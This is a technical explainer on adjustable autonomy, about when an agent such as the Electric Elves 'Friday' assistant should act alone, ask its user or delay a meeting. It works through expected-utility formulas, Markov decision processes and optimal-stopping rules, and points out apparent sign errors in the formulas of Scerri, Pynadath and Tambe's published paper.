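# Markov decision processes for deciding when an agent should act alone, ask its user, or wait

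## The problem: ask the user, act alone, or wait

An agent with adjustable autonomy can change how much it decides for itself while it is operating. The agent may be a robot, a control program in an oil refinery or a software assistant that manages someone's calendar. Sometimes it does best to act alone, but at other times it should hand a decision to a person who knows more, and perhaps take the decision back if that person doesn't respond. Handing over a decision in either direction is called a transfer of control, and the central problem of the field is deciding whether and when to make one.

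A small office example shows most of the difficulty. A research group has a meeting at ten o'clock, and each member has a software assistant. One of these assistants must tell the rest of the group whether its user will be there on time. It has only a calendar and patchy location data, and the user knows much better, so it should ask. But the user may be driving or deep in another conversation, and may not answer while the colleagues sit waiting. If the assistant guesses, it may cancel a meeting that its user was about to join. If it keeps waiting for an answer, it wastes everyone's time. It can also postpone the meeting by fifteen minutes, which gives the user more time to answer but annoys people a little.

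Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built such assistants and used them themselves. Their system, Electric Elves, went into continuous use in June 2000. Nine people each had a personal proxy, named Friday, which tracked its user through calendar entries, GPS, infrared signals inside the building and computer activity (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002, *Electric Elves*). A later retrospective, also titled *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), reports almost a dozen assistants running for seven months. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) give the project's fullest account of when a proxy should decide for its user, and what they believed to be the first formal definition of that problem.

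### The parts of the problem

The problem involves a team with a joint activity that its members can only carry out together. The agent has a role in that activity, and performing the role requires a decision. Any of several entities could make the decision, usually including the agent and its user, and they need not belong to the team. Coordination constraints tie the agent's role to everyone else's. They may require the roles to happen at the same time, in a certain order, or within a total cost. Scerri and colleagues described two decisions from the Electric Elves office in these terms.

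| | Attending a meeting | Choosing a presenter |
|---|---|---|
| Joint activity | The attendees meet | The group holds its research meeting |
| Agent's role | Get the user there at the scheduled time | Run an auction for the presentation slot |
| Decision | Will the user attend on time? | Close the auction and assign the slot, or wait for more bids? |
| Entities able to decide | The user, Friday | The human team leader, the auctioneer agent |
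| Coordination constraint | Everybody arrives together | The most capable willing person gets the slot, with time to prepare |

The agent has two kinds of move. It can transfer control to any entity in the set, including itself, as often as it likes. It can also change the coordination constraints, which in this setting nearly always means gaining time by changing the team's schedule, though this disrupts the team. Postponing an ordinary meeting is often worth the disruption. But the agent can delay the auction only by rescheduling the whole research meeting, which Scerri and colleagues judged too disruptive to be useful.

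The choice is hard because, after asking, the agent can't be sure when the user will answer or how good the answer will be. If it asked by email, it may not even know whether the user has read the question. The agent must choose actions that maximize the team's expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The team's utility is the right measure because a late answer mostly harms people other than the user.

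### A threshold for acting

A well-known earlier method compares the expected utilities of two options once and chooses the option with the larger one. Horvitz (1999) developed it in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for LookOut, a prototype assistant for the Microsoft Outlook mail and calendar program. When a user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability p that the user wanted to look at the calendar or make an appointment. It then had to decide whether to open the calendar and fill in the appointment without being asked.

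Four outcomes are possible, since the user either has the goal or does not, and the program either acts or does not. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility u between zero and one. The two options are then worth

acting: p · u(act, goal) + (1 − p) · u(act, no goal)

not acting: p · u(not act, goal) + (1 − p) · u(not act, no goal)

Let B be the benefit of a wanted action, u(act, goal) − u(not act, goal), and let L be the loss from an unwanted one, u(not act, no goal) − u(act, no goal). Acting is the better option when p · B exceeds (1 − p) · L, which rearranges to

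p > L / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Suppose, with made-up utilities, that a wanted action is worth 1 and its omission 0.4, while leaving an uninterested user alone is worth 1 and bothering that user is worth 0.1. Then B is 0.6, L is 0.9, and the program should act when p is above 0.6. A missed service is worse for a user in a hurry. If the utility of omission drops from 0.4 to 0.1, B rises to 0.9 and the threshold falls to 0.5. Horvitz also considers a user who is concentrating on something else. An unwanted window is worse than usual for that user, so the threshold goes up.

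Asking the user is a third option, with two utilities of its own. A question is usually less irritating than an unwanted action and less useful than a wanted one. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.8 when the user has the goal and 0.7 when the user does not. If the original four utilities stay the same, two thresholds replace the single one. The program should do nothing when p, the probability that the user has the goal, is below about 0.43, ask when p is between 0.43 and 0.75, and act when p is above 0.75. Once somebody has set the utilities, the program only has to compare p with these thresholds.

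This rule is probably a good one for LookOut, but it represents the value of asking as two fixed numbers and leaves out both the probability that the user replies and the time until the reply. When a user didn't reply, LookOut waited for a period that depended on p, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared from the screen. This does almost no harm, because nobody else is waiting to hear whether an appointment has gone into the calendar. Scerri and colleagues write that LookOut does not address a missing or late response. That is true of the threshold rule but slightly unfair to the program, which had a timeout. When they put Horvitz's options into their own model and let the penalty for waiting grow, the best option depended on how fast it grew.

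Weighting the value of asking by the chance of a reply is not enough to repair the rule, because the agent must also account for what happens if the user doesn't reply. If five minutes pass without an answer, the agent can guess, postpone the meeting or wait longer. The value of that situation depends on which of these the agent will do and what it will do after that. The value of asking now therefore depends on the agent's plan, so it can't be a fixed number.

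Other rules of the period had the same gap. Under some, the agent handed control to the user whenever it was very uncertain. Under others, it did so when a mistake could do serious harm or when it lacked the ability to decide. According to Scerri and colleagues, under all of these rules the agent transferred control once and did not revise that choice, usually on the assumption that whoever had control would decide promptly.

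### How the first Electric Elves system failed

The Electric Elves team also began with a one-shot method, but theirs was learned. They borrowed it from CAP, an earlier and successful assistant for scheduling meetings. Whenever Friday had a decision to make, it recorded about a dozen attributes of the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether the user would want it to make such decisions alone in future. C4.5, a standard learning program, used these records to build two decision trees, which reach a decision through a branching series of tests on the attributes. One tree chose the action, and the other determined whether Friday should take it alone or leave the matter to the user.

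Early tests went well, but later, when the second tree gave control to the user, Friday waited for as long as the user stayed silent. Other members of the team wasted time waiting in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a timeout. If the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday acted on the first tree.

Performance improved, and the team put the system into round-the-clock use, where it caused several problems. Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to choose an action. Another Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It was correctly applying a learned rule, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to the other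 attendees. Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Chalupsky and colleagues describe what appears to be the same incident without names, and add that the proxy first tried to ask the user, who was unavailable, and then applied a bad rule when the timeout expired.

These four anecdotes come without a count of the decisions that went right, so we can't use them to estimate how often the system failed. They are more useful as a list of causes. Overgeneralization comes from learning from few examples, and Scerri and colleagues grant that with a very large amount of training data, C4.5 might have learned to weigh the drawbacks of each choice and handle the special cases. The timeout and the 50 postponements are different kinds of problems. In the case of the cancelled research meeting, a short delay would have given the user more time to answer, and Friday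 would not have had to make a risky guess. In the case of the 50 postponements, each one seemed to do little harm on its own, and only a comparison of whole sequences would have shown that one long delay was better.

The five-minute timeout was also the wrong length for many situations. Users took five minutes on average to reply to a dialog box on their workstation, and an hour to reply on a Palm handheld. If the chance of a reply stays the same from minute to minute, as Scerri and colleagues assume in their calculations, a user at the desk replies before the timeout about 63% of the time, and a user with the handheld about 8% of the time. So when users were away from their desks, the system asked them but let the tree decide in roughly nine cases out of ten.

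This second version always followed the plan that the 2002 paper writes as H(5)A, which means giving control to the human, waiting five minutes, then letting the agent decide. The plan works well when Friday's decision would be nearly as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's would be ten times better, as it can be for an important meeting. Scerri and colleagues do not conclude that decision trees are useless for adjustable autonomy. Reply times vary in an office because people leave their desks, but where reply times and waiting costs hardly vary from one decision to the next, one fixed plan may suit every decision, and a tree could learn it from little data.

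### Markov decision processes

A model for this problem has to put the benefit of a good decision on the same scale as the harm from a wrong decision, a delay, or keeping colleagues waiting in a room. It needs probabilities for whether and when the user will answer, and these must be able to change as the user moves about. It also has to look ahead, because the value of asking, or of waiting five minutes, depends largely on what the agent can do afterwards. A threshold on p accounts for the harms, the benefits and some of the uncertainty, but it doesn't look ahead. The decision trees represented none of these explicitly and reflected them only as far as the users' recorded answers did.

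Scerri and colleagues modeled the choice between asking the user, acting alone and waiting as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states, the actions available in each state, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The reward R(s, a) is the expected immediate gain from taking that action, and is negative for a loss. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state must therefore include anything from the past that affects the future.

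A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it follows the policy. For the best policy, the values V(s) satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. In words, a state is worth what its best action earns at once plus the average worth of wherever that action leads. (Many textbooks multiply the second term by a discount factor slightly below one. A decision about a single meeting comes to an end soon enough to do without it.)

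Two states are enough to see the equation work. In the state "open", nobody has yet decided whether the user will attend; in the state "settled", somebody has. Nothing more happens once the matter is settled, so V(settled) = 0. While it is open, the user has the question and the agent can do one of two things each minute. It can act, which earns 15, the quality of its own decision, and settles the matter. Or it can wait a minute, at a cost of 1 to the team. During that minute the user replies with probability p, which earns 45 and settles the matter; otherwise it stays open. The 15, the 45 and the cost of 1 are invented for illustration, while p will come from the reply times above. The Bellman equation for the open state is

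V(open) = max { 15, −1 + 45p + (1 − p) · V(open) }

If waiting is the better action, V(open) equals the second term, and solving for it gives V(open) = 45 − 1/p. The agent eventually gets the user's decision, but loses 1 for each minute of waiting, and the wait averages 1/p minutes. At the desk, a mean reply time of five minutes makes p about 0.181, so waiting is worth about 39.5. The best policy there is to wait, since acting at once is worth only 15. On the handheld, p is about 0.01653 and waiting for the user would be worth about −15.5, so the agent should act at once. Waiting one more minute and then acting would be worth about 14.5, which is still less than 15. The best policy switches between waiting and acting at p = 1/30, where the user has a one-in-thirty chance of replying in any given minute.

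So the same equation, with the same costs, leads to opposite decisions for a user at the desk and a user on the move, which the five-minute timeout could not do. But this small model can never produce a policy of waiting five minutes and then acting, because its state does not include the time. The open state is the same in the fortieth minute as in the first, so a policy must give it the same action. In a real meeting room the fortieth minute is much worse than the first, and a policy can only account for that if the state includes the time. Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of an MDP policy that does include the time. Five minutes before the meeting, if the user has not arrived, Friday asks what to do. At the scheduled start it waits. Five minutes after that, if the user is still missing, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without asking.

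## How to compute the expected utility of a strategy

Friday could follow many strategies, one of which is to ask the user, wait and then postpone the meeting. A strategy is a planned sequence of transfers of control and delays, which the agent follows until somebody makes the decision. Scerri and colleagues write strategies as strings of letters. H gives control to the human, A lets the agent decide, and D delays the joint activity. A number in brackets sets a time limit in minutes, so H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide before control passes to the agent. If the numbers are missing, as in HA, each step happens at whatever time gives the highest expected utility. In ADAH, the agent tries to decide first but may be too slow because its computer is busy with more urgent work. It then delays the activity and tries again. If it still has no decision, it asks the user.

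A strategy must start with H or A, and any of the three letters can follow, so there are 486 possible six-step strings, not counting differences in timing. To choose between them, the agent needs to know the expected utility of each.

### The four ingredients

The calculation needs the quality of each possible decision, the time the user takes to reply, the utility lost by waiting, and the utility a delay gains and loses. Scerri and colleagues chose these four inputs because, in their experience with Electric Elves and other systems, they were the critical ones across a wide range of joint activities.

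In this example, Friday must tell the other attendees of a meeting whether its user is coming. The average reply times, five minutes at the desk and 60 on the handheld, come from Electric Elves. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

Decision quality is the expected utility of the decision that someone would make, before any cost of waiting. It depends both on how often that person or agent is right and on how much a mistake costs. Suppose that a correct announcement is worth 50 to the team and a wrong one costs it 50. If the user is right 95% of the time, the quality of the user's decision is

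Q_H = 0.95 · 50 − 0.05 · 50 = 45

Friday knows less. If it is right 65% of the time, the quality of its decision is

Q_A = 0.65 · 50 − 0.35 · 50 = 15

If a wrong announcement lowered the team's utility by 150 instead of 50, Q_H would fall only to 40, but Q_A would fall to −20. This is why the gap between Q_H and Q_A is wider for important meetings, even if neither the user nor the agent makes more mistakes.

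The second ingredient is the distribution of reply times. Let S(t) be the probability that the user is still silent t minutes after the agent asks, and let f(t) be the probability density of a reply at time t, so that the chance of a reply in a very short interval is f(t) times the length of the interval. The response rate h(t) is f(t) / S(t), the probability per minute that the user answers now, given silence so far. If the response rate is a constant h, then

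S(t) = exp(−ht) and f(t) = h · exp(−ht)

and the average reply time is 1/h. The rate is therefore 0.2 per minute at the desk and 1/60 per minute on the handheld. It depends on what the agent is asking, as well as on where the user is. Users of Electric Elves took about two days on average to decide whether they wanted to present at a research meeting.

The wait cost W(t) is the total cost to the team of having no decision until time t. In the two-state example, waiting cost the team 1 for every minute. A more realistic cost starts small and accelerates. In the example meeting it is

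W(t) = 0.1 · exp(0.1t)

with t in minutes, which doubles about every seven minutes. After 90 minutes there is no further cost, since by then the meeting has failed and the team has nothing more to lose. Scerri and colleagues include such a point in their general model, and otherwise assume only that the wait cost doesn't fall as time passes. They admit that they chose an exponential for their own worked case because it keeps the mathematics clean, and that a polynomial could also have expressed the idea that a long delay is much worse than a short one.

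| Minutes without a decision | Wait cost | Chance of silence so far, desk | Chance of silence so far, handheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 37% | 92% |
| 30 | 2.0 | 0.25% | 61% |
| 60 | 40.3 | under 0.001% | 37% |
| 90 | 810 | under 0.001% | 22% |

The last term is the delay, which has a length d and a penalty c. Postponing a meeting by 15 minutes makes the decision less urgent, because people who know about the delay are not yet sitting in the room. In the model, a delay sets back the clock that determines the wait cost by d. If Friday postpones the meeting by 15 minutes at its scheduled start, the wait cost over the next few minutes grows at the low rate that applied 15 minutes earlier. The penalty c covers the annoyance and the rearranged schedules, and the team incurs it at once. According to Scerri and colleagues, c varies by about a factor of ten, from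 a chat between a few colleagues to a full lecture room at five o'clock on a Friday.

### The utility of one decision

Suppose first that there is no delay and that somebody makes a decision of quality Q at time t. Its utility is the quality minus the cost of having waited for it:

Q − W(t)

A user's reply is worth 45 − 0.16, or about 44.8, to the team after five minutes, but only 45 − 40.3, or 4.7, after an hour.

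A delay makes the calculation slightly longer, because it makes later waiting cheaper but can't refund the waiting that has already happened. Suppose the agent delays the meeting by d minutes at time s, and the decision comes at a later time t. Up to time s, the team has paid W(s). At that moment the clock for the wait cost goes back from s to s − d, and by the time of the decision it has reached t − d. The waiting after the delay therefore costs W(t − d) − W(s − d). If we subtract both of these costs and the price of the delay from the quality of the decision, we get

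Q − W(s) + W(s − d) − W(t − d) − c

W(s − d) has a plus sign because the delay turns the clock back to s − d rather than to zero. After the delay, the team incurs only the increase in wait cost from that point, so we subtract W(s − d) from the cost, which adds it to the expected utility.

In the example where the user replied after an hour, suppose Friday had postponed the meeting by 15 minutes at minute 30, and that postponing subtracts 2 from the utility. The wait cost for the first half hour is 2.0. The second half hour is then counted from minute 15 to minute 45, where the wait cost rises from 0.4 to 9.0, which adds 8.6. After subtracting these wait costs and the 2 for postponing, the reply is worth 32.4, compared with 4.7 without the postponement. The benefit is this large only because the reply came so late. If the user had answered at minute 31, postponing would still have subtracted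 2 but saved almost no wait cost.

The journal's typeset version of Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe's article has a misprint in the running text, which subtracts W(s − d) and adds W(t − d). The table of formulas and the worked formulas in the appendix have the correct signs. With the signs reversed, the reply in the example would have a utility of 49.5, which is more than the user's decision would be worth with no waiting, and the utility would keep rising the longer the user stayed silent.

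### From one decision to a whole strategy

When the agent chooses a strategy, it doesn't know when the user will reply. To compute the strategy's expected utility, it can multiply the value of a reply at each possible moment by the probability density of a reply at that moment, then integrate over time. A strategy with several steps needs a separate term for each period in which a different person or agent has control, or in which a delay has changed the wait cost.

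The simplest strategy is A, in which the agent decides at once:

EU(A) = Q_A − W(0)

There is no integral because nothing about the timing is uncertain. (In the example, W(0) is 0.1 rather than zero, which is a side effect of the exponential formula and makes no practical difference.)

In strategy H, the agent asks the user and waits for as long as it takes. Let m be the time after which the wait cost stops growing. Then

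EU(H) = ∫₀ᵐ f(t) · [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(m) · [Q_H − W(m)]

The integral covers replies that arrive before m, each with the wait cost at the time it arrives. The second term covers users who have not replied by m. In this model they all reply eventually, and the team then gets the quality Q_H but has already incurred the maximum wait cost W(m).

In strategy HA, the agent takes control back at time T if the user hasn't replied:

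EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) · [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) · [Q_A − W(T)]

Here the integral stops at T. With probability S(T), the user is still silent at T, and the agent makes a decision of quality Q_A, with the utility reduced by the team's T minutes of waiting. This term also covers a user who would never have replied, so this strategy, unlike H, doesn't depend on the user eventually answering.

In HDHA, the agent asks, delays the meeting at time s, leaves the decision with the user for a while longer, and takes control back at time T. Its expected utility is

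EU(HDHA) = ∫₀ˢ f(t) · [Q_H − W(t)] dt

\+ ∫ₛᵀ f(t) · [Q_H − W(s) + W(s − d) − W(t − d) − c] dt

\+ S(T) · [Q_A − W(s) + W(s − d) − W(T − d) − c]

The first line covers replies before the delay. It doesn't include c, because the strategy ends when the user decides, before the agent postpones the meeting. The second line covers replies between the delay and time T, and uses the utility derived above for a decision after a delay. The third line covers the case where the user hasn't replied by T, so it uses the agent's decision quality instead of the user's. The density f(t) runs from the first question in all three lines, so postponing the meeting reduces the utility lost to a late reply but doesn't make the user reply sooner.

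The formula for a longer strategy has more terms of the same kind. An agent could find the best strategy by writing down the formula for each one, finding the best times for its steps, and comparing the resulting expected utilities, but there are too many strategies to do this in practice. Dynamic programming finds the best course of action without listing them all.

### The example at the desk and on the handheld

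With the numbers above, the three strategies without a delay have these expected utilities:

| Strategy | User at the desk | User on the handheld |
|---|---|---|
| A: the agent decides at once | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| H: wait for the user indefinitely | 44.8 | about −172 |
| H(5)A: wait five minutes, then decide | 33.8 | 17.2 |

A has the same value in both places because it doesn't depend on the user. H is the best of the three at the desk and by far the worst on the handheld, although the user's decision is equally good in both.

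H collapses because the wait cost grows faster than the user replies. The contribution of a reply at time t to the expected wait cost is the probability density of that reply times its wait cost. If the wait cost is ω · exp(ωt), as it is here with ω = 0.1, this comes to

f(t) · W(t) = h · ω · exp((ω − h)t)

At the desk, h is 0.2, so the exponent is negative. The probability of a late reply falls faster with time than the penalty for it rises, and the expected penalty for waiting is only 0.2. On the handheld, h is about 0.017, so the exponent is positive. Each further minute of possible waiting adds more to the expected penalty than the minute before, and without the 90-minute limit the expected penalty would be infinite.

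On the handheld, the user is still silent after 90 minutes 22% of the time. Each of these cases has a wait cost of 810, and together they account for about 181 of the total expected wait cost of 217. H usually works well in the other 78% of cases. It is hard to see this risk from the average reply time alone, since a reply after exactly 60 minutes would still leave the team with a utility of 4.7.

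The figure of −172 depends heavily on the 90-minute limit, which is one of the invented numbers. If the wait cost stopped growing after 60 minutes, H on the handheld would be worth about 27 and would beat both other strategies. If it kept growing for two hours, H would be worth about −2,600. Scerri and colleagues got even more extreme values for the Electric Elves office, where H was worth −277 for a small meeting with the user in the office, and about −2 × 10¹⁷ for a large meeting with the user away from the department. Losses that large are unrealistic for a meeting, and mostly result from letting an exponential grow for too long. But they show that H can also fail at the desk if the wait cost grows fast enough.

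The five-minute timeout avoids the collapse but loses some utility in both places. At the desk, there is a 37% chance that the user hasn't replied after five minutes, and the agent then makes a decision worth about 14.8. Because the response rate is constant, the user would on average have replied after another five minutes, and waiting for that reply would have been worth about 44.7. The timeout therefore loses about 30 in 37% of cases, which is why H(5)A is worth 11 less than H.

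On the handheld, the user responds before the timeout only 8% of the time, so H(5)A is barely better than A. The wait cost at that point is only 0.16, so the team could wait much longer. Extending the timeout to 30 minutes would raise the expected utility from 17.2 to 25.4. The best time to take control back depends on the response rate, the wait cost and the difference in decision quality between the user and the agent.

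### What the calculation assumes

The example makes two assumptions that the integrals don't require. The first is that decision quality stays constant. This is reasonable if the decision depends on a fixed fact or preference, but as a meeting approaches, users often know better whether they will be on time. Replacing the constant Q_H with a function of time, Q_H(t), accounts for this and makes only the arithmetic harder.

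The other assumption, a constant response rate, means that a user who has been silent for half an hour is exactly as likely to answer in the next minute as one the agent has just asked. Scerri and colleagues call this a reasonable approximation for people who move around during the day, though they support it only with average reply times. The integrals would work with any other distribution, but a strategy with fixed times still couldn't react if the user walked back to the desk at minute ten, when the agent should probably change its plan. An MDP can include the user's location in its state and choose a new action when the location changes.

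The formulas also assume that the agent decides instantly. This matters most when the agent takes back control late. If it took control back at minute 50 and needed ten more minutes to decide, the wait cost would be 40.3 instead of 14.8. A slower agent needs its own distribution of decision times and should start earlier. Current agents that use software tools raise a related difficulty, because an action may fail or have an unexpected result. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that transfer-of-control models could govern when such agents act, ask or return control, but only if the models also cover uncertain tool outcomes, permissions and whether an action can be undone.

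Finally, the formulas assume that each decision is the only one. Scerri and colleagues note that an agent that hands many decisions to the same user becomes less likely to get a prompt answer to any of them. In the example, suppose that two questions reach a user at the desk at the same moment, and that the user answers them one after the other, taking five minutes on average for each. For the second question, the chance of a reply within five minutes falls from 63% to 26%, and the value of H(5)A falls from 33.8 to 22.8, though an agent that considered only that question would still calculate 33.8.

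In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this situation with several agents sharing one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. While an agent waits, it can work on other parts of its task or search for the answer itself, and it withdraws the question if the search succeeds. They prove that no policy that handles each task separately is optimal in general, because the question the person should answer first depends on all the waiting questions. Computing the exact optimum soon becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so they propose an approximation that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. Across 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum, and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. Their model also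 makes the strong assumptions that the person's answers are always correct and that the agents know all the probabilities in advance.

Wang and colleagues also subtract separate penalties for each period in which a task is unfinished, for notifying the person (once), and for the time the person spends answering. The 2002 formulas penalize asking only through the wait, although Scerri and colleagues add a penalty for contacting the user when they turn the model into an MDP. Even a modest penalty can change which strategy is best. On the handheld, H(5)A is worth only 2.3 more than A, so if interrupting the user reduced the team's utility by more than that, Friday would do better to decide at once than to ask and wait five minutes.

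## When to take control back and when to buy time

Friday's five-minute timeout was too short for a user on the handheld, and a 30-minute limit worked better. In a footnote, Scerri and colleagues suggest finding the best time T for the agent to take control back by differentiating the expected utility of HA with respect to T.

Suppose the user is still silent at time T, and the agent waits slightly longer before it decides. If the user replies in that interval, the team gets a decision of quality Q_H instead of Q_A. Whether or not the user replies, the team bears the cost of the extra wait. The derivative is therefore

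dEU(HA)/dT = f(T) · (Q_H − Q_A) − S(T) · W′(T)

where W′(T) is the rate at which the wait cost is growing at time T. Since h(T) is f(T) / S(T), dividing by S(T) gives a simple rule. The agent should keep waiting as long as

h(T) · (Q_H − Q_A) > W′(T)

The left side is how much another minute of waiting is expected to improve the decision, and the right side is how much the team loses by waiting that minute. W(T) doesn't appear, because the team has already lost that amount no matter who decides.

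In the running example, the user's decision is worth 30 more than Friday's, and the wait cost grows at 0.01 · exp(0.1t) per minute. At the desk, the response rate is 0.2, so another minute of waiting is worth 6. The wait cost grows by that much per minute after about 64 minutes, which is when Friday should take control back. On the handheld, another minute is worth only 0.5, so Friday should take control back after about 39 minutes. With these times, the expected utility of HA is 44.8 at the desk and 26.3 on the handheld, where H(5)A was worth 17.2.

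At the desk, H is also worth 44.8, because a user there almost always replies within an hour. But if Friday assumes the user is at the desk when they are actually on the handheld, taking control back after 64 minutes gives an expected utility of 9.9, while waiting indefinitely gives −172. Scerri and colleagues likewise saw in their graphs that the more transfers a strategy contained, the less its utility fell when costs grew quickly and replies were unlikely.

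The best time is not very sensitive to decision quality in this example. If the gap between Q_H and Q_A doubled to 60, Friday should wait only seven minutes longer in either place, because the rate at which the wait cost rises doubles about every seven minutes. So a rough estimate of the gap is good enough for the timing, at least when wait costs accelerate this fast.

### Where the rule goes wrong

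The rule compares deciding now with deciding a moment later, and ignores everything after that, which sometimes matters a lot. Suppose the user is giving a talk for the next 20 minutes and can't see the question, then returns to the desk and replies at the usual rate. The response rate is zero during the talk, so under the rule Friday should decide at once, for a utility of 14.9. If it waits through the talk, its expected utility is about 43.5.

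Mathematicians have studied this kind of rule in the theory of optimal stopping, which deals with when to end a process that could continue. In discrete time, they call it the one-stage look-ahead rule. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* points out that the rule can err only by stopping too early. If continuing for one stage and then stopping is better than stopping now, stopping now can't be optimal. But when the rule calls for stopping, a longer wait may still be better, as it is during the talk.

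Ross's *Infinitesimal Look-Ahead Stopping Rules* (1969) gives conditions under which the continuous-time version is optimal. The main one is that the set of states where the rule stops must be closed, meaning the process can't leave the set after entering it. For Friday, once waiting stops being worthwhile, it must never become worthwhile again. This condition holds if the response rate is constant and the wait cost rises at an increasing rate.

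The cutoff at 90 minutes breaks it, because waiting costs nothing after that and the user might still reply. The expected utility therefore falls after minute 39 but starts to rise again at the cutoff. Whether it rises far enough depends on when the cutoff comes. Here are the values for a user on the handheld:

| Friday takes control back after | Wait cost stops growing at 90 minutes | Wait cost stops growing at 60 minutes |
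|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| 30 minutes | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| 39 minutes | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| 60 minutes | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 90 minutes | −179 | 20.5 |
| 180 minutes | −173 | 25.7 |
| never | −172 | 27.2 |

With the cutoff at 60 minutes, the best plan is to leave the decision with the user permanently, and the rule would not have found this plan. The margin is small, since with a cutoff at 61 minutes H would be worth 25.7 and taking control back at minute 39 would again be better. An agent that uses the rule must therefore compare the rule's answer with the value of waiting forever. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a simple example, a game with a reward of 1 for stopping immediately, 1/2 for stopping one stage later, 1/3 after that, and so on, but 2 for never stopping. The look-ahead rule stops immediately and gets 1 instead of 2.

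### Should a strategy end with the agent?

Scerri and colleagues proved three lemmas that narrow the search for a good strategy. Lemma 1 covers the comparison with waiting forever. Take any strategy that ends with the user in control, and add a final step in which the agent takes the decision back. The longer strategy is better if, at some time t, the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the difference in decision quality:

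E[W(reply time) | silence until t] − W(t) > Q_H − Q_A

The stopping rule covers only the next moment, while this test adds up the whole future wait. On the handheld at minute 39, with the cutoff at 90 minutes, the expected further cost is about 410, far above the difference of 30, so the strategy should end in A. With the cutoff at 60 minutes, that cost never exceeds about 28, so the agent should leave the decision with the user.

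Unlike the condition above, Lemma 1 as printed leaves out users who reply after the cutoff, because its integral stops there. These users incur the largest wait cost, and the paper's own formula for H includes them. If the handheld example had a cutoff at 75 minutes, H would be worth −17 and HA would still be worth 26.3. But the printed left side would never exceed 15, so the lemma would wrongly imply that the agent does best by never taking control back.

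By Lemma 1, a strategy is more likely to end in A when costs grow faster, when the user replies more slowly, or when the agent's decisions are nearly as good as the user's. If the response rate is constant and the wait cost is linear, so that each minute adds the same amount k to the team's cost, neither side of the stopping rule changes with time. When h · (Q_H − Q_A) is greater than k, waiting will be just as worthwhile in an hour as it is now, so the agent should never take control back, and when it is smaller than k, the agent should not ask in the first place.

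In the example, the break-even cost of waiting is 6 per minute at the desk and 0.5 on the handheld. If the cost stops at some cutoff, that can change whether waiting for the user is better than deciding at once, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to start waiting and then give up before the user answers. At 0.6 per minute on the handheld, the cost is above break-even, so by the rule the agent shouldn't ask. But if the cost stops after 90 minutes, waiting for the user is worth 17.0, compared with 15 for deciding at once.

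A long wait with a high total cost doesn't by itself justify a timeout. Scerri and colleagues conclude that even when the total wait cost could become high, the best strategy may be to hand over control once and leave it there. A timeout is justified when something relevant changes during the wait. Accelerating costs are one such change, and a falling estimate of the user's response rate is another. Suppose that each minute costs 1 and that Friday considers the user equally likely to be at the desk or on the handheld. At first, the expected response rate is about 0.11. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the user is on the handheld, and the expected rate falls towards 1/60. It reaches the break-even rate of 1/30 after about 13 minutes, at which point Friday should decide for itself.

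### When a delay is worth its price

Under Lemma 2, adding a delay to a strategy that has none is worthwhile if the expected reduction in wait cost is greater than the cost of the delay, c. The formula that Scerri and colleagues give for exponential wait costs appears to have the wrong sign, so it is worth deriving again.

A delay of d minutes at time s changes the wait cost between s and a decision at a later time t from W(t) − W(s) to W(t − d) − W(s − d). When W(t) = ω · exp(ωt), every cost on the delayed clock is smaller by the factor exp(−ωd), so the saving is

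(1 − exp(−ωd)) · [W(t) − W(s)]

This is never negative, since it is a fixed share of a cost that can only grow. To get the expected saving, we average it over the times at which a decision could come, given that the user is still silent at s and that the agent will take control back at T. With a constant response rate h, the delay is worthwhile if

(1 − exp(−ωd)) · ω · W(s) · [1 − exp(−(h − ω)(T − s))] / (h − ω) > c

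The bracket and the denominator are both positive if h is greater than ω and both negative if h is smaller, so the expected saving is positive in either case.

In the same notation, the printed condition is

−(h − ω) · ω · h · exp(−(h − ω)s) · (1 − exp(−ωd)) > c

The left side is negative whenever h is greater than ω, as it is for the user at the desk. This would mean that even a delay with zero cost does harm, which can't be right because a delay only lowers the cost of further waiting. The printed expression has the form you get by differentiating the product of reply density and wait cost, but the calculation requires an integral. This may be how the mistake arose, though the paper doesn't show the intermediate steps.

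The same 15-minute delay, with a cost of 2, is worthwhile when the user is on the handheld and still silent at minute 15. If Friday still takes control back at minute 39, the delay saves 2.7. But because the delay sets the clock for the wait cost back by 15 minutes, Friday should now wait until minute 54, and the extra chance of a reply adds another 2.2. The total gain is 4.9, which exceeds the delay's cost of 2. Some users reply before minute 15, so no delay is needed. Averaged over all cases, this HDHA strategy is worth 28.5, compared with 26.3 for HA.

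The agent also has to choose when to postpone. If it holds off for another minute, costs keep growing at the faster rate, but the user may reply and save the team the price of the delay. For a delay that is worth making at all, the best moment comes when

W′(s) − W′(s − d) = h · c

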